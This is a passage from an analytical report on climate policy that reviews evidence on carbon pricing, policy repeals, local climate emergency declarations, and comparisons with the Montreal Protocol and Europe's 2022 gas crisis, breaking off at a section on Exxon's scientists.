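Later reviews mostly agree that carbon prices work, but not that they work better than other policies. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (Fernández Salguero, 2025) rated the evidence that carbon prices cut emissions as of moderate certainty, mainly because no government assigns them at random. *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, a 2025 review of all kinds of climate policy by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found a median reduction in emissions of about 5 per cent a year compared with no policy. The OECD's 2026 follow-up, *What makes climate change mitigation policies work?*, found prices, regulations and information policies about equally effective,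 although the effect of carbon taxes grew over time.

These effects are real but small. If every existing carbon price cut the emissions it covers by 6.8 per cent, the total reduction would be about 1.2 billion tonnes a year, or 2 per cent of world emissions.

### Bans, laws and combinations of policies

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) searched four sectors in 41 countries for sudden large falls in emissions relative to a control group, then checked which of about 1,500 policies a government had adopted or tightened around that time. Most evaluations instead start from a policy and look for its effect. They found 69 such falls and matched 63 to at least one policy. The average fall was 19.4 per cent.

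That average describes the successful policies, not a typical one, because the method could not detect small effects. The matching is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 1,500 policies were spread over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, which averages one every two or three years in each sector of each country. A search within a couple of years of any date would therefore often find a policy by chance.

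Bans and phase-outs of fossil fuel heating went with falls in emissions of about 32 per cent when governments combined them with other measures, but only about 13 per cent alone. Taxation was the only kind of policy that worked about as well alone as in combination, or better, in every sector. In Britain, emissions from electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for power companies in 2013. The government had also tightened air pollution standards, supported renewable power and announced a phase-out of coal. According to INET Oxford's *Our climate policy explorer shows which climate policies have succeeded*, no other British sector had a comparable fall.

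Together, the 63 successes cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, the energy economist Michael Grubb objected that the search missed thousands of smaller measures that reinforce one another. *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) tried to include them by relating 3,917 policies in 43 countries to carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output. It estimated that the policies together lowered emissions in 2022 by 3.1 billion tonnes. This method is weaker at separating cause from correlation, because countries that pass many climate policies may also differ in other ways that reduce emissions.

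They also found that policies were associated with faster progress in countries that had long-term emission targets and a dedicated energy or climate ministry. Riskification should produce this kind of institution, so the finding is modest evidence in its favour. However, a country that already takes climate change seriously is more likely to set up such a ministry.

In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) analysed 1,092 laws and executive orders in 133 countries. They found that each one lowered carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 0.78 per cent in its first three years and by 1.79 per cent after that. They put the total saving in 2016 at 5.9 billion tonnes, towards the upper end of published estimates.

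Acts of parliament accounted for nearly all of the effect, and executive orders had no significant effect. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a climate emergency would let leaders bypass parliament. But many of the orders only stated aspirations, and few if any used emergency powers, so the result does not show that a forceful emergency decree would fail.

### Restraint compared with subsidy

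Prices, caps and bans make people give something up, whereas a subsidy pays them to choose an alternative. Taxpayers fund the subsidy, but few notice its cost as they would a petrol tax.

Carbon pricing has grown quickly from a small base. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), revenue rose from below $30 billion in 2016 to more than $107 billion in 2025, and the average price doubled in a decade to nearly $21 a tonne. There are now 87 carbon prices, seven more than a year earlier, covering just over 29 per cent of world emissions. Much of the recent growth in coverage came from China, which extended its emissions trading system to heavy industry, as S&P Global reported in 2025.

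Public spending on energy has grown by more in absolute terms than revenue from carbon prices. The International Energy Agency's *State of Energy Policy 2026* estimates that this spending has doubled since 2019 to $405 billion a year, nearly four times carbon price revenue. Governments clearly find it easier to spend money on energy than to charge for carbon, though not all of this spending supports clean alternatives.

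The typical carbon price is also low. At $21 a tonne, it adds about 5 US cents to a litre of petrol. Many companies pay even less because governments give them free allowances. If emitters paid the average price on every tonne covered, governments would collect more than $300 billion a year, about three times what they collect now.

Some apparent restraint doesn't reduce emissions. For example, a company can buy offsets, which are credits for emissions cuts that others claim to have made. Fernández Salguero cites a meta-analysis in which Benedict Probst and colleagues estimated that fewer than 16 per cent of the credits they examined represented real reductions.

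In 2025, governments weakened or delayed efficiency rules covering 30 per cent of regulated energy use and tightened rules covering 17 per cent, according to the IEA. The largest change was to American fuel economy standards for cars. Climate action had already been growing more slowly since 2021, and it grew by only 1 per cent in 2024 on the OECD's index of policies and their strictness.

### Three reversals

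Australia began charging large emitters A$23 a tonne in July 2012. Prime Minister Julia Gillard had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under a government she led, and the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to "axe the tax". The government compensated households with tax cuts and higher pensions, but Abbott won the 2013 election and Parliament repealed the charge in July 2014. Nobody knows with much confidence what it achieved, because the studies of it that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found had a high risk of bias.

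In 2023 a new Labor government tightened a different scheme, which sets declining emission limits for about 200 large industrial sites. It has a similar purpose to the old carbon price, but it does not appear on most voters' bills.

Canada's federal fuel charge started in 2019 at C$20 a tonne and reached C$80 in 2024, which added nearly 18 Canadian cents to a litre of petrol. The government returned about 90 per cent of the money to households, but drivers saw the charge every time they filled up, while the rebate arrived four times a year. The Conservatives campaigned against the charge with Abbott's slogan. Mark Carney, whose Liberal Party had introduced it, removed it in April 2025, shortly before an election. British Columbia scrapped its consumer carbon tax the same day, after almost seventeen years. Canada kept its carbon price for heavy industry. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing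 revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* attributes a 20 per cent fall in the world's carbon tax revenue in 2025 largely to the end of the Canadian charge. Revenue from emissions trading systems, which mostly charge companies, rose by 13 per cent.

The United States never had a national carbon price. Its main climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, relied on tax credits for clean energy. Many of the new factories were in districts that voted Republican, and supporters expected the jobs to protect the law, but Congress repealed some of the credits in July 2025. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency also rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. By comparison, leaving the Paris Agreement mainly affects the country's pledges.

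The American case shows that subsidies are not necessarily safer from repeal than restraint is. By the IEA's figures, the American repeal, the end of European recovery funds and smaller Chinese subsidies for renewables together cut expected government energy spending for 2025 to 2030 by a quarter.

### What protected the measures that lasted

The EU Emissions Trading System has operated since 2005 and has survived recessions, the 2022 gas crisis and changes of government in every member state. It has lasted partly because of its legal status. The European Commission proposed a carbon and energy tax in 1992, but EU taxes need unanimous consent and the proposal failed. Emissions trading counted as environmental law, so a large majority of governments could adopt it together with the European Parliament. Repealing it would require the same procedure, so no single national election can end it.

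The system also cost companies little at first. They received nearly all their allowances free, and in 2013 the price fell below €5 a tonne. The EU later withdrew surplus allowances, and the price passed €80 in December 2021. By then, companies had planned around the system and national governments relied on the revenue. The planned extension to heating and road fuel, which households would notice, has been harder to introduce, and governments have delayed it from 2027 to 2028.

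Sweden's carbon tax has lasted even though it is visible and expensive. Sweden introduced it in 1991 as part of a reform that also cut income tax, and the rate later rose above $100 a tonne. Julius Andersson found that the tax kept transport emissions 6.3 per cent lower in an average year than they would have been without it. But in 1993 Sweden cut the rate for industry to a quarter of the general rate, which removed opposition from the companies with the most to lose.

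Physical changes can preserve a policy's results even if the policy is repealed. Britain's last coal power station closed in 2024, and abolishing the carbon price would not bring the coal stations back.

### How governments argued for them

Governments usually give several reasons for a policy at once. The table lists the most prominent ones:

| Measure | Main arguments at adoption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
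| Sweden's carbon tax, 1991 | Tax pollution more and income less | Survived, with relief for industry |
| Ontario's coal phase-out, promised in 2003 | Cleaner air and better health | Completed in 2014 and never reversed |
| EU ETS, 2005 | The cheapest way to meet the Kyoto target | Survived and became stricter |
| British Columbia's carbon tax, 2008 | A threat to life on Earth, with tax cuts in return | Consumer tax ended in 2025 |
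| Australia's carbon price, 2012 | Economic reform and clean energy | Repealed in 2014 |
| Britain's minimum carbon price, 2013 | Investment in low-carbon power | Helped to end coal power by 2024 |
| Canada's fuel charge, 2019 | Polluters should pay, and most families would gain | Ended in 2025 |
| US clean energy tax credits, 2022 | Jobs, manufacturing and lower bills | Partly repealed in 2025 |

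No kind of argument was clearly linked to success. British Columbia's government argued for its carbon tax in terms of survival, and the tax lasted longer than Australia's. But it did not last as long as the EU ETS, which officials had promoted as cost-effective. Some of the American tax credits did not last, despite the economic case for them. Eight well-known cases are too few to rule out an effect of framing, but how visible a policy was to voters and how easy it was to repeal fit the outcomes better.

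Ontario offers the closest comparison, because the same government inherited two climate measures. Doug Ford became premier in 2018 and cancelled the province's eighteen-month-old emissions trading system within weeks, but he kept the coal ban. The health argument may have given the ban wider support. Ford also had much less to gain from reversing it, since the coal stations had already closed and the ban did not add to the price of gasoline.

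## What followed when governments declared a climate emergency

Governments mostly argued for those eight measures on grounds of cost, health or fairness, and seldom mentioned survival. Since 2016, more than 2,000 governments, most of them local councils, have declared a climate emergency, and researchers have begun to study what those governments did next.

### The spread of declarations

Darebin, a council in the northern suburbs of Melbourne, made the first declaration on 5 December 2016. The Australian campaigners David Spratt and Philip Sutton had already argued in their 2008 book *Climate Code Red* that declaring a state of emergency would move governments away from business as usual. Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman counted only 26 local governments with declarations at the end of 2018, but 919 a year later (*Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments’ Declarations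 of Climate Emergency*, 2021).

The surge in declarations followed the IPCC's October 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming and coincided with the school strikes and Extinction Rebellion's street protests. Campaigners cited the report when they asked councils to declare a "climate emergency", although the report did not use that phrase.

By November 2024, 2,364 jurisdictions in 40 countries had declared a climate emergency, according to ICLEI Oceania (2024), the regional office of a network of local governments. They included the national governments of New Zealand, Fiji and Vanuatu. But the movement had almost stopped growing. *Crisis as catalyst?* (Hölscher, Smeds and colleagues, 2025) reports only 109 declarations since 2022.

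### What a declaration does in law

A climate emergency declaration usually has no legal force. A council passes a resolution declaring an emergency, and often promises a target or a plan in the same text, but it gains no new powers or money. The same is true of parliaments. The House of Commons declared its emergency through an opposition motion, and ministers still needed separate legislation to change the 2050 target.

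A statutory emergency works differently because it gives a government extra legal powers for a limited time. On 29 November 2026 the mayor of Los Angeles declared a local emergency over El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that can bring heavy rain to California. The mayor acted under the city's code, and the council had ratification of the declaration on its agenda five days later, according to CivicFM's *Votes on ratifying the Mayor's Declaration of Emergency of November 29, 2026* (2026). During a local emergency, California law lets a city issue binding orders, including curfews. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make temporary laws in an emergency, but these lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Such powers are better suited to dealing with a flood than to replacing a country's boilers and cars, which takes decades.

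Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021), in *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?*, contrast the declarations with the COVID-19 pandemic, when powerful national governments suspended people's freedoms. Hölscher and colleagues cite research in which local officials stressed that their emergency was "not an official civil defence emergency" and "not a centralisation of power".

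In the Copenhagen School's terms, a council that declares a climate emergency has accepted a claim of emergency, but it can take few exceptional measures. The declarations therefore test only the effect of emergency language without emergency powers.

### Plans, staff and money

Howarth and colleagues interviewed sixteen academics, policymakers and campaigners for their study of London, where 28 of the 32 boroughs declared a climate emergency between January 2019 and January 2020. Most set a target of net zero by 2030. The declarations were so alike that councils may have copied a template, and one interviewee doubted that much thought had gone into the target dates. Several interviewees called the declarations statements of intent or political gestures, since councils lacked the powers and money to carry them out. Others thought the declarations had brought local groups together and prompted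 action.

Bromley, one of the four boroughs that did not declare an emergency, set a target of 2029, a year earlier than most of its neighbours. One policymaker thought nearly every borough was doing more than before, including some that avoided the word "emergency". Interviews like these show how insiders understood the declarations but cannot establish what the councils would have done without declaring.

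In *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation?* (2019), Harvey-Scholes analysed 237 British declarations. 67 per cent set a deadline for cutting emissions, almost always the council's first, and 89 per cent started work on a climate plan or a report about what to do. But some deadlines covered only the council's own buildings, vehicles and services, which generally produce less than 5 per cent of the emissions in its area. More than half of the councils wrote to the national government, mainly to ask for powers and resources.

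Few councils set aside money when they declared a climate emergency. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues read 300 declarations from 24 countries and classified the outcomes the councils intended. About a fifth promised new planning work, and 8 per cent promised a new committee or similar body. Only 10 included any funding, and only 7 committed the council to moving away from fossil fuels. In the German town of Villingen-Schwenningen, officials suggested that a declaration "would not hurt". Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues also found none of the authoritarian measures that some critics of emergency language had feared, and concluded that the declarations were not evidence of successful securitization. The study counted only intentions, and a council may spend more or less than it first promised.

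Research on what councils did after declaring an emergency is mixed. In 2021 the Environmental Law Foundation, a British charity, found many examples of useful work but concluded that in many instances "the action does not match the rhetoric". The charity found that many councils had no clear milestones or monitoring for their targets, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*.

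Hölscher and colleagues, who drew on about eighteen studies, found clearer effects inside town halls. Many councils appointed climate officers, opened dedicated offices or set up teams that worked across departments. Staff numbers often rose, but so did workloads. Few councils changed their regulations or financial incentives. *Potentials of Climate Emergency Declarations for degrowth transformations* (Brokow-Loga and Krüger, 2023) found a similar mixture in Berlin and Constance, where officials largely carried on as before but also gave some political impetus for change. A climate officer's salary is a cost, but few voters would notice it, and it reduces emissions only if the officer's work leads to other measures.

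Two studies from 2025 examined Victoria, the Australian state where the movement began. In one, Judy Bush and Andréanne Doyon looked at the 39 councils that had declared an emergency by the end of 2022, about half of the state's total. According to *Beyond the words*, a summary of the study on the campaign website Climate Emergency Declaration, 34 of them later produced a dedicated climate plan. Most plans concentrated on mitigation and adaptation and gave less attention to fairness or biodiversity. However, 38 of the 39 councils also belonged to regional climate alliances, which help to shape their members' climate work, so the declarations may not have led to the plans. The study covered only councils that had declared an emergency and did not establish whether their emissions had fallen.

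*Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025) compares councils that declared an emergency with others. The researchers used a large language model to find relevant passages in more than 90 policy documents and check them for signs of a "climate emergency mode". Councils that had declared an emergency showed more of these signs, and the researchers concluded that a declaration influences policy and goes "beyond symbolic politics".

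That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. A council that has declared an emergency is likely to use the language of emergency in its plans, so the model may partly have detected vocabulary. The comparison also covers only what councils wrote, not what they budgeted. Councils with keen residents and councillors would probably have written bolder plans even without a declaration.

### Keen places declare first

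The declarations show signs of this selection problem. In nearly a quarter of those that Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues read, the council cited its existing environmental record as a reason for declaring, while only 9 per cent mentioned local damage that climate change had already done. In London, Conservatives ran all four boroughs that did not declare an emergency.

Figures from the British climate charity Carbon Copy show how easily selection could mislead. Its *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* found that emissions per person fell by 9.3 per cent between 2017 and 2019 in areas aiming for net zero by 2030, compared with 5.9 per cent in areas aiming for 2050, but acknowledged that this did not prove cause and effect. Most British councils that declared an emergency did so only in 2019, usually setting their targets at the same time, so the targets can hardly have caused a fall that began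 in 2017. These places were probably already cutting emissions faster when they set their targets. If they had kept their lead of 3.4 percentage points over the next two years, a careless analyst would have credited the declarations with all of it.

### Cars and emissions

In the strongest test so far, *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?*, Maennig and Rohde (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare electric car registrations from 2015 to 2023 in German districts with and without declarations. They found no significant effect.

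This result is more convincing if greener districts were more likely to declare and their residents were already switching to electric cars faster, because the declarations should then have looked effective even if they did nothing. But other differences between districts could have hidden an effect. For example, if cities were more likely to declare, many of their residents may have had nowhere to charge a car or no need to own one. A result that is not statistically significant also doesn't rule out a small effect. And the study tests only whether a declaration changes what residents buy, so it would miss changes in what the council itself does, such as insulating schools.

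No published study appears to have measured how declarations affected emissions. Britain would suit such a study because the government publishes emissions estimates for every local authority. But most councils declared within months of one another, and the pandemic disrupted emissions the following year. Few places remain for comparison, since about 96 per cent of the population lives in areas where councils have declared an emergency, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *UK*. A council also directly controls only a small share of local emissions, so its declaration could have a real effect too small to detect.

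### Councils that withdrew their declarations

In 2019 the geographer Mike Hulme suggested that once a government had declared a climate emergency, it was hard to see how it could undeclare it. In practice, councils have needed only a majority vote. One of the first to withdraw its declaration was Port Macquarie-Hastings, in New South Wales, and several others have followed since 2025:

| Council | Date of vote | What happened to climate policy |
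|---|---|---|
| Port Macquarie-Hastings, Australia | February 2022 (7–2) | Kept, without the word "emergency" |
| Mornington Peninsula, Australia | April 2025 (6–5) | Climate emergency plan ended, with new projects to be justified one by one |
| Durham, England | July 2025 | Council declared a "social care emergency" instead |
| Newcastle-under-Lyme, England | July 2026 | Target for 2030 ended, electric bin lorries cancelled |

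Durham was the first British council to scrap its climate emergency declaration. It had recently come under the control of Reform UK, a right-wing party that opposes net-zero targets. The party has also scrapped declarations at other councils, including Derbyshire and Kent (Barber, 2026, *Reform council proposes scrapping climate emergency declaration*). In July 2025, Pembrokeshire, in Wales, instead set up a working group to review what its declaration had cost and achieved.

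Opponents of the declarations argued largely about money. On the Mornington Peninsula, the council had spent about A$11.7 million on climate programmes over three years, and critics complained about a A$534,000 urban forest plan that had not yet produced any trees. Leaders in Newcastle-under-Lyme said that dropping their net-zero plans would save £6.2 million, according to *Council calls off climate emergency declaration* (Lepone, 2026). A month earlier, *Council to ditch net zero agenda in bid to save £2m* (Lepone, 2026) had put the expected saving at just over £2 million. In Durham, a Liberal Democrat councillor countered that the council's climate programmes had saved more than £13 million in the past year, partly through energy efficiency.

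Some councils did spend money after declaring an emergency, though they might have spent part of it anyway. The electric bin lorries come closest to costly restraint, since the council would have paid for them early and they would have reduced emissions, but the council dropped the plan after political control changed.

North Northamptonshire's Conservative administration declared a climate emergency in 2021. In 2025 the council's new Reform leaders postponed its carbon neutrality target from 2030 to 2050, and in September 2026 Reform councillors proposed withdrawing the declaration. One of them, Leon Gibbs, objected to declaring an emergency "while simultaneously working towards a target 24 years away". Gibbs's party had set that date, but his objection would apply to any council that declares an emergency and then plans at an ordinary pace.

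Withdrawals are still rare among the more than 600 British councils that have made declarations. Some councils, in Britain and elsewhere, have renewed their commitments. Darebin and neighbouring Yarra updated their climate emergency plans when the first ones expired, and Chichester, in England, approved a new five-year plan in July 2025.

A legal duty on councils to act on climate change would be harder to reverse than a declaration, because a new majority on a council could not repeal it. The Local Government Association, which represents councils in England and Wales, was working on a proposal for such a duty but shelved the work after Reform UK and the Conservatives opposed it, as Peters reported in *LGA shelves statutory climate duty* (2026).

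## Comparison with the ozone layer and with energy supply crises

Climate policy alone cannot show whether governments held back because of how they described the danger or because fossil fuels are hard to give up. Comparison with other dangers can help separate the two explanations. Governments treated damage to the ozone layer largely as a scientific risk, and they accepted binding limits on the chemicals that caused it. When Russia cut Europe's gas supplies in 2022, European governments used the language of security and emergency.

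### How the ozone treaty came about

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy it. Governments then acted in stages:

- In 1977 the US Congress banned CFCs in aerosols from the following year. Pump sprays were a cheap alternative.
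- In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which promised research and monitoring but no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica.
- In September 1987 the Montreal Protocol obliged rich countries to halve their CFC use by 1998.
- In March 1988 scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole.
- In 1990 and 1992 governments turned the 50 per cent cut into a complete ban and added other chemicals.

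The Montreal Protocol's first binding cuts came before scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole. Its preamble refers to "precautionary measures", and its parties must review the limits at least every four years in light of new science. The IPCC later recommended the same cycle of acting, observing and revising for climate change.

CFCs were much easier to control than carbon dioxide. Around twenty companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of it, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue.

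The United States, the largest producer, also had little reason to free-ride, because restraint was in its own interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. These estimates depend on debatable values for lives saved far in the future, but the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold.

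The protocol gave other countries a reason to join by restricting trade in CFCs with non-members and threatening to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. A country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers, and a factory could not escape the rules by moving to such a country and exporting its goods back. All 198 parties eventually ratified, and they have rarely needed to penalize one another. In November 2025 they suspended a member's trade rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trade in one group of chemicals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

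The treaty gave developing countries a grace period, during which they could increase their use of CFCs. Since 1990, a fund has also paid their extra cost of complying. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier rounds. Technical advisers had first estimated a need of $1.3–1.8 billion, which donors including the United States considered inflated. Both amounts are far smaller than the $120 billion target for climate adaptation that governments could not agree on at COP31.

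### Whether substitutes already existed

A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that industry already had substitutes for CFCs. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned the 14 most promising substitute molecules. The comparison group was chemicals with similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone.

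Few patents or articles mentioned substitutes for CFCs before the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Dugoua's main estimate is that the treaty increased patents by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A more cautious estimate puts the increases at 135 and 180 per cent. The number of patents rose gradually, whereas companies that had been hiding a breakthrough would probably have rushed to patent it once governments signed.

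Companies could easily make some cuts from the start by recycling CFCs or wasting less. But refrigerators and air conditioners needed substitutes whose toxicity and behaviour nobody yet understood well. Dugoua argues that the 1987 target reflected what industry thought feasible, and that the research needed to meet it lowered the expected cost of going further. A modest but binding limit thus helped create the substitutes that made a complete ban acceptable.

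### The recovery of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but the gases already in the air take decades to break down. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen only about a third of the way back to where it stood before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Chlorine and bromine from the controlled gases were still declining, according to preliminary findings for the 2026 assessment summarised in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025*.

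The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of the trend because it depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed the 2026 hole's size to an unusually powerful ring of polar winds. The hole would have been larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their peak level.

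The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators were told to expect leaks of only about 0.5 per cent. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical figure at 3.6 per cent in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. Use of these raw materials also grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If the leaks continue, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in about 2073, seven years later than they otherwise would.

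### How much framing can explain

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can treat a danger as a risk and still agree to binding limits. It is weaker evidence that risk language led to those limits, since the costs, the producers and the trade rules all favoured agreement. It is only a partial example of costly restraint because, although the cuts reduced the danger and have lasted, companies bore most of the visible cost.

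Ozone loss also frightened people. A "hole" in the sky and a higher risk of cancer are easier to picture than a rise in average temperature. Donald Hodel, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, drew ridicule in 1987 for reportedly suggesting that people could rely on hats and sunglasses. Fear may have influenced governments, but it probably did not drive the search for CFC substitutes, since Dugoua found that patents rose about as much for substitutes with no use in consumer products as for those with one.

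A later amendment to the protocol allows a closer comparison. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, ten months after the Paris conference, the protocol's parties met in Kigali and agreed on binding schedules for reducing HFCs. The danger was climate change, the governments were largely the same as in Paris, and no council had yet declared a climate emergency. But HFCs had workable substitutes and relatively few producers, and the protocol's trade rules and fund were already in place.

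The Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, has 173 ratifications. The US Senate, which never approved the Kyoto Protocol, approved the amendment 69 to 27 in 2022. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Governments described both HFCs and carbon dioxide as climate risks but accepted binding limits on HFCs and not on carbon dioxide, so the nature of each problem probably explains most of the difference in how governments treated them.

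### The gas emergency of 2022

Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and cut deliveries sharply after invading Ukraine. In July 2022 the European Commission published a plan called "Save gas for a safe winter", and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, accused Russia of blackmail. The plan asked every member state to use 15 per cent less gas from August to March than its average over the previous five years.

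Governments agreed six days later, under a treaty article for emergencies that does not require the European Parliament's consent. This closely resembles the sequence the Copenhagen School describes, in which an audience accepts a threat and then allows leaders to bypass normal procedure. But the target was voluntary, and governments never declared the alert that would have made it binding.

The EU beat its target, using about 18 per cent less gas than the five-year average. Over the whole of 2022, gas demand fell by 55 billion cubic metres (bcm), or 13 per cent, from the year before, a record drop according to OSW's *EU* (2023), a summary of IEA figures by a Warsaw research institute. MNI's *IEA Places Most of the European Gas Saving's on Warm Weather* gives the agency's first estimates of the causes. The last two columns below are rough conversions of those shares:

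| Cause | Share of the fall | Gas saved | Change in carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild weather | About a third | 18 bcm | −36 million tonnes |
| Switching to dirtier fuels, mainly coal and fuel oil | At least 25% | 14 bcm | Up to +28 million tonnes |
| Lower demand from industry | Just over 20% | 11 bcm | −22 million tonnes |
| Structural reductions | About 20% | 11 bcm | −22 million tonnes |

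The conversion assumes that burning 1 bcm of gas releases about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and that coal releases twice as much for the same output. Fuel oil is cleaner than coal, so the increase from switching was probably smaller than the figure in the table. Even so, excluding the effects of the weather and the drop in industrial demand, the changes nearly cancel out. The EU's total carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell by about 2.5 per cent in 2022, but emissions from its power stations rose. Drought and repairs to French nuclear reactors had added to the demand for coal.

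Some people did choose to use less. The IEA estimated that households turned their thermostats down by about 0.6°C on average, partly in response to government campaigns. It calculated that changes in behaviour, fuel poverty and fuel switching together saved at least 7 bcm in buildings, about an eighth of the total fall in demand. That figure includes families who could not afford to heat their homes, so not all of the saving was voluntary. Spain banned heating above 19°C in shops, offices and public buildings, but according to GIS Reports' *Averting a full-blown gas crisis in Europe*, the rule was obsolete by New Year's Day, when Bilbao reached 25.1°C.

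Prices probably had more effect than appeals to security. Wholesale gas prices peaked in August 2022 at more than ten times their usual level. Fertiliser makers shut plants because gas was so expensive and restarted production when prices dropped in October, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *European Gas demand key factors to keep an eye on in 2023* (2023). When officials proposed extending the 15 per cent target to March 2024, a Council of the EU document warned that savings would be "significantly more difficult to achieve" because prices had fallen by two-thirds or more. Fear of a shortage had also eased by then, so the two influences are hard to separate.

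Governments also set aside more than €500 billion to shield households and companies from high energy prices. Their fastest achievements were in expanding supply. Germany built its first terminal for liquefied gas in about 200 days and brought coal power stations back into service. The EU used emergency powers to speed up permits for renewable power.

Gas demand fell by about another 7 per cent in 2023, largely because wind, solar and recovering nuclear output replaced gas in electricity generation. The drop therefore outlasted the emergency, but it came more from new equipment than from continued sacrifice.

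### Energy security and the Strait of Hormuz

A country can secure its energy supply with clean fuels or dirty ones. After the 1973 oil crisis, France lowered its emissions by building nuclear power stations, which were producing about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990. The United States, also worried about depending on imported oil, passed a law in 1978 that stopped most new power stations from burning oil or gas. This favoured coal and helped to raise the country's emissions.

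Importing countries faced the same choice when the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026. About a fifth of the world's oil and about a fifth of its trade in liquefied gas normally pass through the strait, which lies between Iran and Oman. Governments again turned to fuel-saving measures. The usual ones, which the IEA had listed for an oil shortage in 2022, include lower speed limits, working from home and car-free Sundays. They can take effect within days, but they are also easy to drop.

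Lower consumption during such a closure is poor evidence of willingness to sacrifice, because there is less fuel to buy. Emissions could rise or fall. People burn less oil, but most of the Gulf's liquefied gas goes to Asia, where coal is often the alternative.

Climate Action Tracker argues that the closure exposed the danger of depending on fossil fuels and that the case for renewables has never been stronger. But it also finds that climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", a period that includes both energy crises.

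### The cases side by side

| Case | Main framing | Cost of restraint | Who had to act | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, from 1987 | Scientific risk | Modest, mostly for companies | About twenty main producers | Some ready, others developed after the treaty | Binding limits, then an almost complete phase-out |
| HFCs, from 2016 | Climate risk | Modest | Relatively few producers | Mostly available | Binding limits, with use falling since 2023 |
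| Carbon dioxide, from 1992 | Mostly risk, with some emergency language | High in many sectors | Nearly every state, company and household | Cheap for electricity, expensive for much of industry | Mostly voluntary pledges, with fossil fuel emissions still rising in 2025 |
| EU gas, 2022 | Security emergency | High, though governments covered part of it | 27 governments and millions of users | Coal, oil, imported gas, renewables | Fast fall in demand, with a small part from deliberate restraint |
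| Hormuz closure, 2026 | Energy security | High | Importing countries worldwide | Other suppliers, coal, renewables | Fuel saving during a shortage, with an uncertain effect on emissions |

Five cases that differ in so many ways cannot show how much each feature contributed to success. The two successes both had few producers, modest costs and trade penalties. Having few actors is not enough by itself, since only a handful of states could have built nuclear weapons in 1946 and they still failed to agree on controls.

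However, a single case can refute a general rule. CFCs show that governments can adopt binding limits without declaring an emergency, and the gas crisis shows that an emergency can push countries towards dirtier fuels. To learn how much framing adds, researchers would need a case that the table lacks, either a danger that governments treated as an emergency even though it had few producers and good substitutes, or one that they overcame while calling it a risk even though it had many users and expensive substitutes.

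## How the fossil fuel industry used doubt and delay

CFC makers also questioned the science at first. In the 1970s DuPont argued that nobody had proved CFCs harmed the ozone layer, but promised to stop making them if reputable evidence appeared. In March 1988, after scientists had established the cause of the ozone hole, DuPont announced that it would stop. It could afford to lose its CFC sales, but an oil company that made the same promise would have put most of its revenue at stake, so it had a much stronger reason to keep disputing the science.

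### What Exxon's scientists predicted

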